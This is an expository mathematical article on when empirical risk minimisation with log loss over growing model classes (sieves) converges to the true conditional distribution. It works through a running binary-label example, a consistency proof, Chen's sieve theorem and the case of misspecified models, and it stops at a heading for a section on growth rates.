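# Consistency of empirical risk minimisation over growing model classes

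## What does it mean for a learned conditional model to converge to the truth?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a standard way of fitting a statistical model. It chooses, from a class of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the data. An estimation method is consistent if its result converges to the truth as the amount of data grows without limit. Many models predict one quantity from another, such as a diagnosis from a scan or the next word from the words before it. For these models, the truth is a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each output given the input. As the data grows, ERM converges to that distribution for some model classes but stays far from it for others.

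The data are $n$ pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ drawn independently from the same distribution. The true probability of output $y$ at input $x$ is $p(y|x)$. A conditional model $q(y|x)$ gives a probability distribution over outputs for every input. (For continuous outputs, $p$ and $q$ are densities, and the sums below become integrals.) In the running example, the input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the output is a label, 0 or 1, and $p(1|x) = 0.2 + 0.6x$. Both labels can occur at every input, so even a perfect model cannot predict the label with certainty.

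### Log loss and KL divergence

The log loss of a model on one pair is $-\log q(y|x)$, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output that occurred. Its average over the data is the sample risk, and its expectation over a fresh pair is the true risk:

$$R_n(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log q(Y_i|X_i), \qquad R(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y|X)\right].$$

ERM minimises $R_n$ because nobody can compute $R$ without knowing the true distribution. To see what a low $R$ would be worth, add and subtract $\log p(Y|X)$ inside the expectation:

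$$-\log q(Y|X) = -\log p(Y|X) + \log\frac{p(Y|X)}{q(Y|X)}.$$

The expectation of the first term on the right is the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. For the other term, hold the input at $x$ and average over outputs. The result is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$. Averaging over inputs as well gives the risk identity:

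$$R(q) = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|X)\,\|\,q(\cdot|X)\big)\right].$$

The entropy does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the truth has the lowest possible true risk, and the excess risk of any other model is its average KL divergence. In the example, a model that gives both labels probability 1/2 at every input has true risk $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The conditional entropy is about 0.631, so the model's average KL divergence is about 0.062.

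Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, states that this identity requires $\log p$ and $\log q$ to have finite expected size and the model not to rule out anything that can happen. With finitely many labels, the entropy is always finite, and the identity holds even when the second condition fails, because both sides are then infinite. Laplante also stresses that the equivalence is specific to the divergence from truth to model. Minimising log loss does not in general minimise the reverse divergence, from model to truth.

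*Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) treats the conditional density as an ordinary density in $x$ and $y$ together, measured relative to the distribution of inputs. It can then apply existing results on ordinary density estimation without modelling how the inputs arise.

### Why the minimum over all models fails

Empirical risk minimisation over the class of all conditional models can fail to converge to the truth, even though the class contains it. In the example, the sampled inputs are all different with probability one, so a model can give probability 1 to the label $Y_i$ at each $X_i$. Its sample risk is then zero, the lowest possible. One such model gives probability 1 at every other input to the label of the nearest sampled input. At every $x$, this model gives probability zero to a label that occurs at least a fifth of the time, so its KL divergence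 from the truth is infinite at every input. The sample risk stays zero and the divergence stays infinite however large the sample is.

The memoriser is not the only minimiser. Another model copies the sampled labels at the sampled inputs and equals $p(y|x)$ everywhere else. It too has zero sample risk, yet its average KL is zero, because $n$ single points have no weight in an average over a continuous range. The unrestricted minimum simply leaves the predictions at new inputs undetermined. (It matters here that the inputs are distinct. If there were only ten possible inputs, each would recur with conflicting labels, and ERM over all models would return the label frequencies, which do converge to the truth.)

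The problem is worse for densities, because the minimum may not exist. Geman and Hwang (1982), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation by the Method of Sieves*, point out that no density attains the maximum of the likelihood when the density is unrestricted. Suppose a density consists of narrow blocks of width $h$ and mass $1/n$, one on each of the $n$ data points. Its value at each point is $1/(nh)$, so the likelihood is $(nh)^{-n}$. As $h$ shrinks, the density approaches a row of spikes and the likelihood grows without bound.

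### Sieves and the two errors

The remedy, which Geman and Hwang credit to the statistician Ulf Grenander, is to maximise over a constrained set of models and relax the constraint as the sample grows. Grenander called the sequence of sets a sieve. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, define it as a nested sequence of classes, here $\mathcal{Q}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{Q}_2 \subseteq \cdots$, whose union is dense in the full space, meaning that some sequence of members comes arbitrarily close to any target in that space. They also accept a near-minimiser in place of an exact one, provided its sample risk exceeds the minimum over the class by at most a tolerance that shrinks to zero.

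A model class can keep growing without becoming dense in the continuous functions. Shen and colleagues note that if the total size of the output weights in a network with one hidden layer stays below a fixed bound, adding hidden units forever still reaches only a smoother subset of those functions. To keep the class from growing too fast, Chen (2007), in *Large Sample Sieve Estimation of Semi-Nonparametric Models*, requires the number of parameters to grow slowly with the sample size.

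Two errors pull against each other here. In the terms of Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, approximation error is the distance from the target to the closest network of a given architecture, and estimation error is the distance from that ideal network to the estimated one. Barron measures both in squared error. For log loss the natural unit is excess risk, and for a fitted model $\hat q$ from a class $\mathcal{Q}$ the split is exact:

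$$R(\hat q) - R(p) = \underbrace{\inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} R(q) - R(p)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat q) - \inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} R(q)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

By the risk identity, the left side is the average KL of the fitted model.

A histogram shows the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. The model divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $k$ equal cells and uses one probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each. ERM sets each probability to the fraction of 1s in its cell, or to the nearer limit if that fraction falls outside the range. In the running example, the approximation error is about $0.07/k^2$, and the expected estimation error is about $k/(2n)$ as long as every cell holds plenty of data. With $n = 10{,}000$, one cell gives an average KL of about 0.062, nearly all of it approximation error. Sixteen cells reduce the total to about 0.001.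 With 1,024 cells, each holds only ten or so data points, and the estimation error alone is above 0.05, which cancels most of the improvement over one cell. With far more cells than data points, nearly every occupied cell holds a single label, and the histogram is close to a memoriser again.

Without the limits at 0.01 and 0.99, a cell that happened to contain only 1s would give label 0 probability zero, and that one cell would make the average KL infinite. Such a lower limit on the model's probabilities is called a density floor.

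### Which distance, and which kind of convergence

Log loss controls average KL. Uniform KL, the largest divergence over all inputs, is a stricter measure. Small uniform KL implies small average KL, but not the reverse. Suppose a model equals the truth except on an interval of width $1/n$ around $x = 1/2$, where it gives label 1 probability 0.01. Its average KL is about $1.6/n$ and goes to zero, while its uniform KL stays above 1.6. Results that build on a learned model may need uniform convergence. For instance, *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) has a proposition that assumes consistency uniformly over a compact set, which average convergence does not guarantee.

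Statisticians also use two distances that, unlike KL, are symmetric and never exceed 1. At a given input, total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one event, and Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |p(y|x)-q(y|x)|, \qquad \mathrm{H}^2(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{p(y|x)}-\sqrt{q(y|x)}\Big)^2.$$

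Total variation and Hellinger distance go to zero together, because $\mathrm{H}^2 \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt2\,\mathrm{H}$. Both are small when KL is small, since $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality) and $2\mathrm{H}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$. Pinsker's inequality also holds between averages over inputs, because the square root is concave. The sixteen-cell histogram has an average KL of 0.001, so its probabilities are off by at most about 0.022 on average. Laplante uses a bound of the same form for prediction regions, which are sets that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The mismatch between the learned region and the ideal one is at most three times the square root of an average KL, plus a term that vanishes as the amount of calibration data grows.

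The converse implications fail in general. If the model in the last example instead gives label 1 probability zero on the narrow interval, the average total variation still goes to zero, but the average KL is infinite at every $n$. A consistency theorem in a weaker distance therefore proves less. *Partition Tree* (2026) gives conditions under which a piecewise-constant estimator, similar to a histogram but with cells that depend on the data, is consistent in $L^1$, the integrated absolute difference between densities. This is a total-variation result and does not establish convergence in KL.

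The fitted model depends on a random sample, so its average KL is random and can converge to zero in more than one sense. It converges in probability if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. It converges almost surely if, with probability one, it goes to zero along the sequence of fits to a single growing data set. Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, but the converse is false. For example, a procedure could fail at sample size $n$ with probability $1/n$, independently for each $n$, and otherwise fit the truth exactly. The chance of failure goes to zero, so the procedure converges in probability. But $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ diverges, so with probability one the procedure fails infinitely often and does not converge almost surely.

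### Controlling a whole class at once

For one fixed model, the ordinary law of large numbers guarantees that sample risk approaches true risk. ERM does not pick its model in advance, though; the choice depends on the same data that measure the risk. Wellner (2001), in *Revision of Section 4.4*, shows that the ordinary law is not enough for such data-dependent choices and that a uniform law of large numbers is:

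$$\sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} |R_n(q)-R(q)| \to 0.$$

This fails for the class of all models, because the memoriser has zero sample risk and infinite true risk at every $n$. It holds for the one-cell histogram, because the gap is at most 4.6 times the difference between the observed fraction of 1s and 1/2 for every model in the class. Wellner gives a general version, due to Lucien Le Cam, which requires a compact set of parameters, a loss that is continuous in the parameter, and a single function with finite expectation that bounds the size of the loss at every parameter value.

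Compactness is the most troublesome condition once the class grows, and proofs often use a weaker one, relative compactness. A set is relatively compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges, possibly to a point outside the set. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is relatively compact, even though $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \ldots$ converges to 0, which is outside the set. The set of whole numbers is not relatively compact, because $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ has no convergent subsequence.

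Proofs that a set of functions is relatively compact usually rely on equicontinuity, which means that one bound on how fast a function can change holds for every function in the set. The set of all functions with slope at most 1 is equicontinuous, but the set $\sin x, \sin 2x, \sin 3x, \ldots$ is not, even though each function in it is continuous. A sieve can lose this property as it grows, as happens with the networks of Shen and colleagues. If the output weights have total size at most $V$ and the weights into each hidden unit have total size at most $M$, the network's output changes by at most $VM/4$ per unit change in the inputs, and the class is compact. But $V$ and $M$ go to infinity with the sample size, so no single bound holds for the whole sequence of classes.

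### From Wald to neural networks

Abraham Wald proved the prototype of these consistency theorems in 1949, for a fixed and compact set of parameters. In Wellner's restatement, the expected log-likelihood of any wrong parameter is lower than that of the true one by a KL divergence. Compactness keeps this gap away from zero outside any neighbourhood of the truth, and a one-sided uniform law of large numbers extends the gap to the sample, so the estimates converge almost surely. Wald's result concerned the actual maximum of the likelihood. Kraft and LeCam (1956) observed that most other work dealt only with well-chosen roots of the likelihood equations, and they used examples to show that this was not an adequate substitute.

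Grenander's method of sieves (1981) removed the restriction to a fixed set of models, and Geman and Hwang proved general consistency results for it a year later. Halbert White applied the method to neural networks and, as Barron reports, showed in 1990 that the overall risk of an estimated network converges to zero as the sample size and the number of nodes go to infinity, with the network growing at a controlled rate. This result was for regression, where the target is a mean. *Improved rates and asymptotic normality for nonparametric neural network estimators* (Chen and White, 1999) extended network sieves to conditional densities, which are the target under log loss.

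Wald's 1949 method of proof is still used where the number of parameters is fixed. *Fitting Dynamic Conditional Densities to Cross-Sectional Returns with Persistent Tail Intensities* (2026), a paper on financial returns, proves that its likelihood criterion converges uniformly near the true parameter. It also expresses the gap between the expected criterion at the true parameter and at any other as an average KL divergence. Almost sure convergence of the estimator to the true parameter then follows, much as in Wald's proof.

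## How does the convergence proof work, step by step?

The convergence proof for ERM over a sieve first bounds the average KL of the fitted model by quantities that shrink as the sample grows. It then extends the result from average KL to uniform KL, and only this second step needs compactness of the fitted models. The theorem below covers a simple case, in which inputs and outputs are bounded and every output is possible at every input.

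### The theorem

The inputs lie in a compact set $\mathcal{X}$ and the outputs in a compact set $\mathcal{Y}$. In ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded. The outputs are either continuous or drawn from a finite set of labels, and in the continuous case every open patch of $\mathcal{Y}$ has positive volume. The true $p(y|x)$ is strictly positive and continuous in $x$ and $y$ together. A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, so $p$ has a positive lower bound, and $\log p$ is continuous and bounded.

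A model starts from a score, which is a continuous function $g(x,y)$ such as the output of a neural network. Exponentiating and normalising the score gives probabilities:

$$q_g(y|x) = \frac{e^{g(x,y)}}{\int_{\mathcal{Y}} e^{g(x,y')}\,dy'}.$$

When the outputs are labels, the integral is a sum, and the formula is the softmax at the end of most neural classifiers. The norm $\|f\|$ is the largest value of $|f(x,y)|$ over all inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. A sequence of functions $f_n$ converges uniformly to $f$ if $\|f_n - f\|$ goes to zero.

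The theorem has five assumptions:

- Dense sieve: the classes $\mathcal{Q}_n$ are nested, and for every $e > 0$ some class contains a model whose score is within $e$ of $\log p$ everywhere.
- Uniform law: the largest gap between sample and true risk, $\Delta_n = \sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_n}|R_n(q)-R(q)|$, goes to zero in probability.
- Near-minimisation: the sample risk of the fitted model $\hat q_n$ exceeds the minimum over $\mathcal{Q}_n$ by at most a tolerance $\eta_n$ that goes to zero.
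- Full support: every open patch of $\mathcal{X}$ has positive probability of containing an input.
- Relative compactness: with probability one, the fitted log-densities $\log\hat q_1, \log\hat q_2, \ldots$ form a relatively compact set under uniform convergence.

Under the first three assumptions, the average KL of $\hat q_n$ goes to zero in probability. Under all five, the uniform KL and $\|\log\hat q_n - \log p\|$ also go to zero in probability.

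### From scores to probabilities

The proof uses a short lemma to get from the dense-sieve assumption, which is about scores, to conclusions about KL divergence. The lemma is that if $\|g - \log p\| \le e$, then the uniform KL from $p$ to $q_g$ is at most $2e$.

To prove it, exponentiate the hypothesis, which gives $e^{-e}p(y|x) \le e^{g(x,y)} \le e^{e}p(y|x)$ at every input and output. Now integrate over $y$. Since $p$ integrates to 1, the normalising integral $Z(x) = \int e^{g(x,y)}dy$ lies between $e^{-e}$ and $e^{e}$, so $|\log Z(x)| \le e$. The log-ratio of truth to model is then a sum of two small terms:

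$$\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q_g(y|x)} = \big(\log p(y|x) - g(x,y)\big) + \log Z(x).$$

Each term is at most $e$ in size. The KL divergence at $x$ is the average of this log-ratio over outputs, so it is at most $2e$ for every $x$.

The bound $2e$ is enough to prove consistency, but it is far from tight when $e$ is small. Let $U = g - \log p$. The divergence at $x$ equals $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{U-\mathbb{E}U}]$, with the expectation over outputs drawn from $p(\cdot|x)$. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this by one eighth of the squared range of $U$. The range is at most $2e$, so the divergence is at most $e^2/2$. At $e = 0.1$, the $2e$ bound is 0.2 and the sharper bound is 0.005.

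The running example, with $p(1|x) = 0.2 + 0.6x$, shows the same difference. Let the model's log-odds of label 1 be a continuous curve made of $k$ straight pieces of equal width, with values between $-4.6$ and $4.6$. With $k = 1$ this is logistic regression. A straight line that matches the true log-odds at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ is off by at most 0.078 in between. Adding the same amount to both labels' scores does not change the model, so we can split this error evenly between them, which gives $e = 0.039$. The lemma then bounds the uniform KL by 0.078, the sharper version bounds it by 0.00076, and the actual value is about 0.00066. As $k$ grows, the largest error in the log-odds shrinks like $1/k^2$.

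Ma, Liang and Li (2026, *Behavior Learning (BL)*) prove the lemma as a step towards an approximation theorem for their architecture, which scores outputs with a learned utility function. One block of the architecture contains a network with a single hidden layer of tanh units. By the classical universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a compact set to within any chosen $e$. This still holds if the output weights must be non-negative, because $\tanh(-h) = -\tanh(h)$, so negating a hidden unit's input has the same effect as negating its output weight.

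This argument works only if $p(y|x)$ is strictly positive. If $p(y|x)$ were zero somewhere, $\log p$ would be minus infinity there, and no continuous score could stay within a finite distance of $\log p$.

### From sample risk to average KL

Let $q$ be any model in $\mathcal{Q}_n$. Adding and subtracting sample risks gives

$$R(\hat q_n) - R(q) = \big[R(\hat q_n)-R_n(\hat q_n)\big] + \big[R_n(\hat q_n)-R_n(q)\big] + \big[R_n(q)-R(q)\big].$$

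The first and third brackets are gaps between sample and true risk for a member of the class, so each is at most $\Delta_n$. The middle bracket is at most $\eta_n$, because $\hat q_n$ nearly minimises the sample risk. Now subtract $R(p)$ from both risks and choose $q$ to be as good as the class allows. By the risk identity, the excess risk of $\hat q_n$ is its average KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat q_n)\big] \;\le\; 2\Delta_n + \eta_n + \alpha_n, \qquad \alpha_n = \inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_n}R(q) - R(p).$$

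The expectation is over a fresh input, with the fitted model held fixed. $\Delta_n$ goes to zero by the uniform law, and $\eta_n$ does by assumption. The approximation error $\alpha_n$ is the smallest average KL in the class. It is at most the smallest uniform KL, so it also goes to zero by the approximation lemma, which proves the first conclusion of the theorem.

The argument does not require the fitted models to have a limit, or even a subsequence with a limit. They could become increasingly jagged functions of $x$ while their average KL still goes to zero. Compactness of $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ is needed only to make $\alpha_n$ go to zero. The inequality holds for unbounded data too, as long as the risks are finite.

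The mode of convergence carries over. If $\Delta_n$ goes to zero almost surely, then so does the average KL.

The inequality is a poor guide to the speed of convergence. In the one-cell histogram from the running example with $n = 10{,}000$, the observed fraction of 1s typically misses 1/2 by about 0.005. The gap for the worst model in the class is 4.6 times this, so $2\Delta_n$ is typically about 0.046. The expected estimation error is 0.00005, nearly a thousand times smaller. The bound is loose because $\Delta_n$ is the worst gap over the whole class, including models with probabilities near 0.01 or 0.99 that ERM would never choose here. Only the fitted model requires a bound over the whole class. The comparison model $q$ does not depend on the data, so a bound for that single model suffices for the third bracket.

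### From average KL to uniform KL

The remaining step is to show that the fitted log-densities converge uniformly to $\log p$, using full support, relative compactness and the fact that the average KL tends to zero.

The first step is to remove the randomness. A sequence of random numbers converges to zero in probability exactly when every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges to zero almost surely. The average KL of the fits converges to zero in probability, so any subsequence of the fits has a further subsequence along which it converges to zero almost surely. We then fix one growing data set for which this convergence holds and the fitted log-densities are relatively compact, so the rest of the argument concerns a non-random sequence of functions.

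Suppose the fitted log-densities did not converge uniformly to $\log p$ along this subsequence. Then infinitely many of them would be at least some uniform distance $c > 0$ from $\log p$. By relative compactness, some sequence of these converges uniformly to a continuous limit $h$. This limit, like the truth, may lie outside every class $\mathcal{Q}_n$.

Four facts identify $h$:

1. The function $e^h$ is a conditional density. Uniform convergence of the log-densities makes the densities converge uniformly too, so their integrals over $\mathcal{Y}$, all equal to 1, converge to the integral of $e^h$.
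2. Its average KL is zero. At every input, replacing $\log\hat q_n$ by $h$ changes the divergence by at most $\|\log\hat q_n - h\|$, which goes to zero. So the average KL of $e^h$ is the limit of the average KL of the fits.
3. Its KL is zero at every single input. The divergence from $p(\cdot|x)$ to $e^{h(x,\cdot)}$ is a continuous function of $x$ and never negative. If it were positive at one input, it would be positive on a patch around that input. By full support the patch has positive probability, and the average would be positive.
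4. It equals $p$ everywhere. Zero divergence at $x$ means that $e^h$ and $p$ agree for almost every output, and two continuous functions that agree almost everywhere on $\mathcal{Y}$ agree at every point.

So $h = \log p$. But $h$ is a limit of functions that all stay at least $c$ away from $\log p$, which is a contradiction. The fitted log-densities therefore converge uniformly to $\log p$ along the further subsequence, for almost every data set, and hence in probability along the whole sequence. Uniform KL follows at once. The divergence at an input averages $\log p - \log\hat q_n$ over outputs, so

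$$\max_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\hat q_n(\cdot|x)\big) \le \|\log p - \log\hat q_n\|.$$

A continuous version of the earlier narrow-interval example shows why the proof needs relative compactness. The $n$th model adds a tent-shaped bump of height 1 and width $1/n$, centred at $x = 1/2$, to the true log-odds. The average KL again goes to zero. Any uniform limit of these models would have to equal the truth away from 1/2, and by continuity at 1/2 as well. But every model's log-odds are off by 1 at that point, so no subsequence converges uniformly and the proof cannot obtain the limit $h$. Full support also matters, because if inputs never fell above 1/2, a limit could be wrong there and still have zero average KL.

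Ma and colleagues use a similar subsequence argument to prove their consistency theorem, but they require relative compactness of the network's parameters instead of its log-densities.

### Chen's Theorem 3.1

Chen proves consistency much more generally, for an estimator that nearly maximises a sample criterion over a sieve $\Theta_1 \subseteq \Theta_2 \subseteq \cdots$. The parameter can be a function, the data can be dependent over time, and the theorem holds for any chosen distance $d$. Log loss is the case in which the criterion is minus the risk, the parameter is the conditional model and the true parameter is $p$. In this case, Chen's conditions correspond to the five assumptions above, with some differences.

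Identification is the condition that wrong models have a visibly worse true criterion. Chen requires that any member of the $k$-th class at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from the truth falls short by at least $\delta(k)g(\varepsilon)$. Here $g(\varepsilon)$ is positive, and the factor $\delta(k)$ is positive but may shrink as the class grows. Under log loss the shortfall is an average KL, so the condition reads

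$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big] \ge \delta(k)\,g(\varepsilon) \quad\text{whenever } q\in\mathcal{Q}_k \text{ and } d(p,q)\ge\varepsilon.$$

The difficulty of this step depends on the distance $d$. If $d$ is average total variation, Pinsker's inequality gives a shortfall of at least $2\varepsilon^2$ for every model in every class, so $\delta(k) = 1$ works with no further check. If $d$ is the uniform distance between log-densities, $\delta(k)$ can tend to zero as $k$ grows. In the class of log-odds curves with $k$ straight pieces, a bump of height $\varepsilon$ at a single joint has width $2/k$ and gives an average KL of order $\varepsilon^2/k$, so $\delta(k)$ can be no larger than order $1/k$. Chen calls an estimation problem well-posed if a criterion value close to the optimum forces the parameter to be close to the truth, and ill-posed otherwise. In these terms, log loss is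 well-posed in average total variation and ill-posed in the uniform distance over all continuous positive densities.

As above, the sieve's classes must be nested, and some sequence of their members must converge to the truth. The members need not approximate every other possible target.

Continuity requires the true criterion to be upper semicontinuous on each class, meaning that its value at the limit of a convergent sequence is at least the limit superior of its values along the sequence. It also requires the criterion of the approximating members to approach that of the truth, with an error much smaller than $\delta(k)$. Continuity is automatic in the uniform distance between log-densities, because two models whose log-densities differ by at most $e$ have risks that differ by at most $e$. It can fail in total variation, because a small total variation distance does not bound the KL divergence.

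Chen also requires each class to be compact, which, together with semicontinuity, makes the estimator well defined. But compactness of each class does not make the sequence of fitted models relatively compact, and the same is true for the network sieve of Shen and colleagues. The theorem above does not need each class to be compact, because it assumes that a near-minimiser exists and that its risk is a well-defined random quantity.

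The last condition is that the sample criterion converges uniformly to the population criterion over each class. Let $k(n)$ be the index of the class used at sample size $n$. The largest gap between the two criteria over that class and the optimiser's tolerance must both be much smaller than $\delta(k(n))$.

With these conditions in place the proof is brief. Suppose the fitted model is at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from the truth. Identification bounds its average KL from below, and the risk decomposition bounds it from above:

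$$\delta(k(n))\,g(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat q_n)\big] \;\le\; 2\Delta_n + \eta_n + \alpha_n.$$

By the other conditions, the right side is much smaller than $\delta(k(n))$, so the probability of this event goes to zero. Chen's proof does not need a convergent subsequence, so it offers a second route to uniform KL. In principle, the fitted log-densities need not be relatively compact, provided the errors on the right shrink faster than the smallest excess risk that a narrow bump in the class can produce. For the curves with $k$ pieces, the errors must be much smaller than $1/k$, which limits how fast $k$ may grow with $n$.

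Uniform convergence over every fixed class implies uniform convergence over the class used at sample size $n$ only if the classes grow slowly enough. Chen remarks that the implication holds if $\delta(k)$ stays away from zero, which is false if read literally. For example, uniform convergence holds for histograms with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 and any fixed number of cells. But with $n^2$ cells, the class contains histograms that nearly memorise the sample. Their sample risk is near 0.01, while their true risk is at least the conditional entropy of 0.631, so the gap between the two risks never closes. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes convergence over the growing classes directly.

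In *Uniform Convergence in Probability and Stochastic Equicontinuity*, Newey (1991) shows that, for a fixed compact class with equicontinuous limiting criteria, uniform convergence in probability is equivalent to convergence in probability at each parameter value together with stochastic equicontinuity. Stochastic equicontinuity means, roughly, that at all large sample sizes the sample criterion changes little between nearby parameters with high probability. The proof covers the compact set with finitely many small neighbourhoods, applies the convergence at each parameter value to their centres, and uses equicontinuity inside each neighbourhood.

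Log loss satisfies Newey's condition in the uniform distance, because if two log-densities differ by at most $e$ everywhere, their sample risks differ by at most $e$ on every data set. So if all the classes $\mathcal{Q}_n$ lie within one relatively compact set of log-densities, the uniform law holds however fast the classes grow. Strong compactness can therefore replace a growth condition, but it requires a single bound, fixed in advance, on how rapidly any model in any class may vary.

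### White and Wooldridge's earlier version

Chen's theorem extends a corollary that Halbert White and Jeffrey Wooldridge proved in 1991 for dependent data whose distribution may change over time. As Chen restates it, the corollary has a stricter identification condition. For each $\varepsilon$, the criterion at the truth must exceed by a fixed amount its value at every parameter in the whole space at least $\varepsilon$ away, which corresponds to a constant $\delta(k)$. The corollary also requires the sieve to approximate every member of the space, whereas Chen requires it to approximate only the truth.

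For log loss with average total variation, the stricter identification condition holds by Pinsker's inequality. It fails with the uniform distance over all continuous positive conditional densities, because bumps of fixed height can be arbitrarily narrow, which makes the shortfall arbitrarily small. Chen's condition can still hold because each class limits how narrow a bump can be.

If the whole parameter space is compact, an upper semicontinuous criterion with a unique maximum also satisfies the stricter condition. As in the subsequence argument, if models at distance $\varepsilon$ from the maximiser had shortfalls approaching zero, a subsequence would converge to a second maximiser. The theorem above assumes relative compactness only for the models that ERM selects.

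### When the sieve never reaches the truth

If the sieve is not dense, the approximation error $\alpha_n$ falls to some limit $\alpha > 0$. The risk decomposition still holds, and no model in the class has average KL below $\alpha_n$, so the average KL of the fitted model converges to $\alpha$. If exactly one model attains $\alpha$, it is the KL projection of the truth onto the class, and under suitable conditions the fitted model converges to it.

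White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) made this the standard account of what maximum likelihood does when the model is wrong. The estimator converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not contain the correct values of the parameters that interest the researcher. White credits Berk and Huber with earlier, independent work on consistency. Huber built on Wald's conditions, while Berk took a Bayesian approach and mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation only in passing. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extended the analysis to conditional models, both correct and incorrect.

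In the running example, the true log-odds are slightly curved, so logistic regression has a small error that more data cannot remove. As the data grow, the fit approaches its KL projection, the line $2.595(x - \tfrac12)$, which gives label 1 a probability of about 0.215 at $x = 0$, where the true probability is 0.2. The average KL for this projection is about 0.00008. The one-cell histogram has a much larger permanent error, because its projection is 1/2 at every input, with the average KL of 0.062 found earlier.

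For a conditional model, the projection also depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs in the example were uniform between 0 and 1/2, the one-cell histogram would converge to 0.35 instead of 0.5, even though $p(y|x)$ is the same. This dependence disappears when the sieve is dense and the inputs have full support, because the true $p(y|x)$ minimises the divergence at every input.

The projection may not exist or may not be unique. For example, suppose a class contains two models, one that gives label 1 probability 0.3 everywhere and one that gives it 0.7. In the running example, half of all labels are 1s on average, so the two models have the same true risk. ERM chooses 0.7 when more than half of the sampled labels are 1s and 0.3 when fewer than half are. With probability one, the majority label changes infinitely often as the sample grows, so the fitted model never converges,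 even though its average KL stays constant at about 0.149.

Convexity rules this out. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. A theorem of Li (1999), which *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023) restates, covers any convex class whose smallest KL divergence from the truth is finite. Every sequence in the class whose divergence approaches this smallest value has the same limit, and its log-densities converge to the limit's log-density in average absolute difference under the true distribution. The class need not be compact. The limit may lie outside the class and may have total probability less than 1. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) extends the existence result from log loss to other losses, where the minimiser may also lie outside the class. Li's theorem applies to conditional models too, if each is multiplied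 by the common distribution of inputs to give a joint density. However, classes of neural networks with a fixed number of units are generally not convex, because averaging two networks' probabilities usually requires a larger network.

In exponential families, the uniqueness of the projection follows instead from the strict convexity of the normalising term in the weights. The log-density in these models is a weighted sum of fixed functions plus this normalising term. *Fast adaptive estimation of log-additive exponential models in Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2016) uses a growing family of this kind as a sieve for ordinary densities, and the projection exists for every size of the family. The maximum likelihood weights are a function of the sample averages of the fixed functions. Applying the same function to the true averages gives the projection, so for a family of fixed size, convergence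 follows from the ordinary law of large numbers.

Projections also exist for some classes that can't be described by finitely many parameters, such as the log-concave densities, whose logarithms are concave functions. *Theoretical properties of the log-concave maximum likelihood estimator of a multidimensional density* (2009) proves, under very weak conditions on the true density, that exactly one log-concave density is closest to it in KL divergence and that the estimator converges to that density. This holds even if the true density has two separate peaks, which no log-concave density can have.

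With dependent data, consistency can fail even when it is weakened to mean convergence to the best approximation in KL divergence rather than to the truth. Shalizi notes in a review that White's later monograph on misspecification examines such failures.

### Which assumption gives which conclusion

| Assumption | Role in the proof | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Compact input and output sets, continuous and strictly positive truth | Makes the true log-density continuous and bounded | Continuous scores can come close to it everywhere at once |
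| Dense sieve | Sends the approximation error to zero | The limiting average KL is zero; otherwise it is that of the best available approximation |
| Uniform law over the growing classes | Closes the gap between sample and true risk | Low sample risk implies low true risk |
| Near-minimisation | Bounds the optimiser's excess sample risk | The fitted model competes with the best in its class |
| All of the above | Risk decomposition | Average KL goes to zero |
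| Full support, in addition | Turns zero average KL of a continuous limit into zero KL at every input | The limit equals the truth at every input |
| Relative compactness of the fitted log-densities, in addition | Supplies a uniformly convergent subsequence | Uniform KL goes to zero |
| Chen's identification condition in the uniform distance, with errors much smaller than its factor | Replaces the subsequence argument | Uniform KL goes to zero without relative compactness |
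| Convex class with finite smallest KL, if the sieve is not dense | Makes the limit unique | The fitted log-densities converge, on average, to the log-density of the KL projection |

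## How fast may the model class grow with the data?

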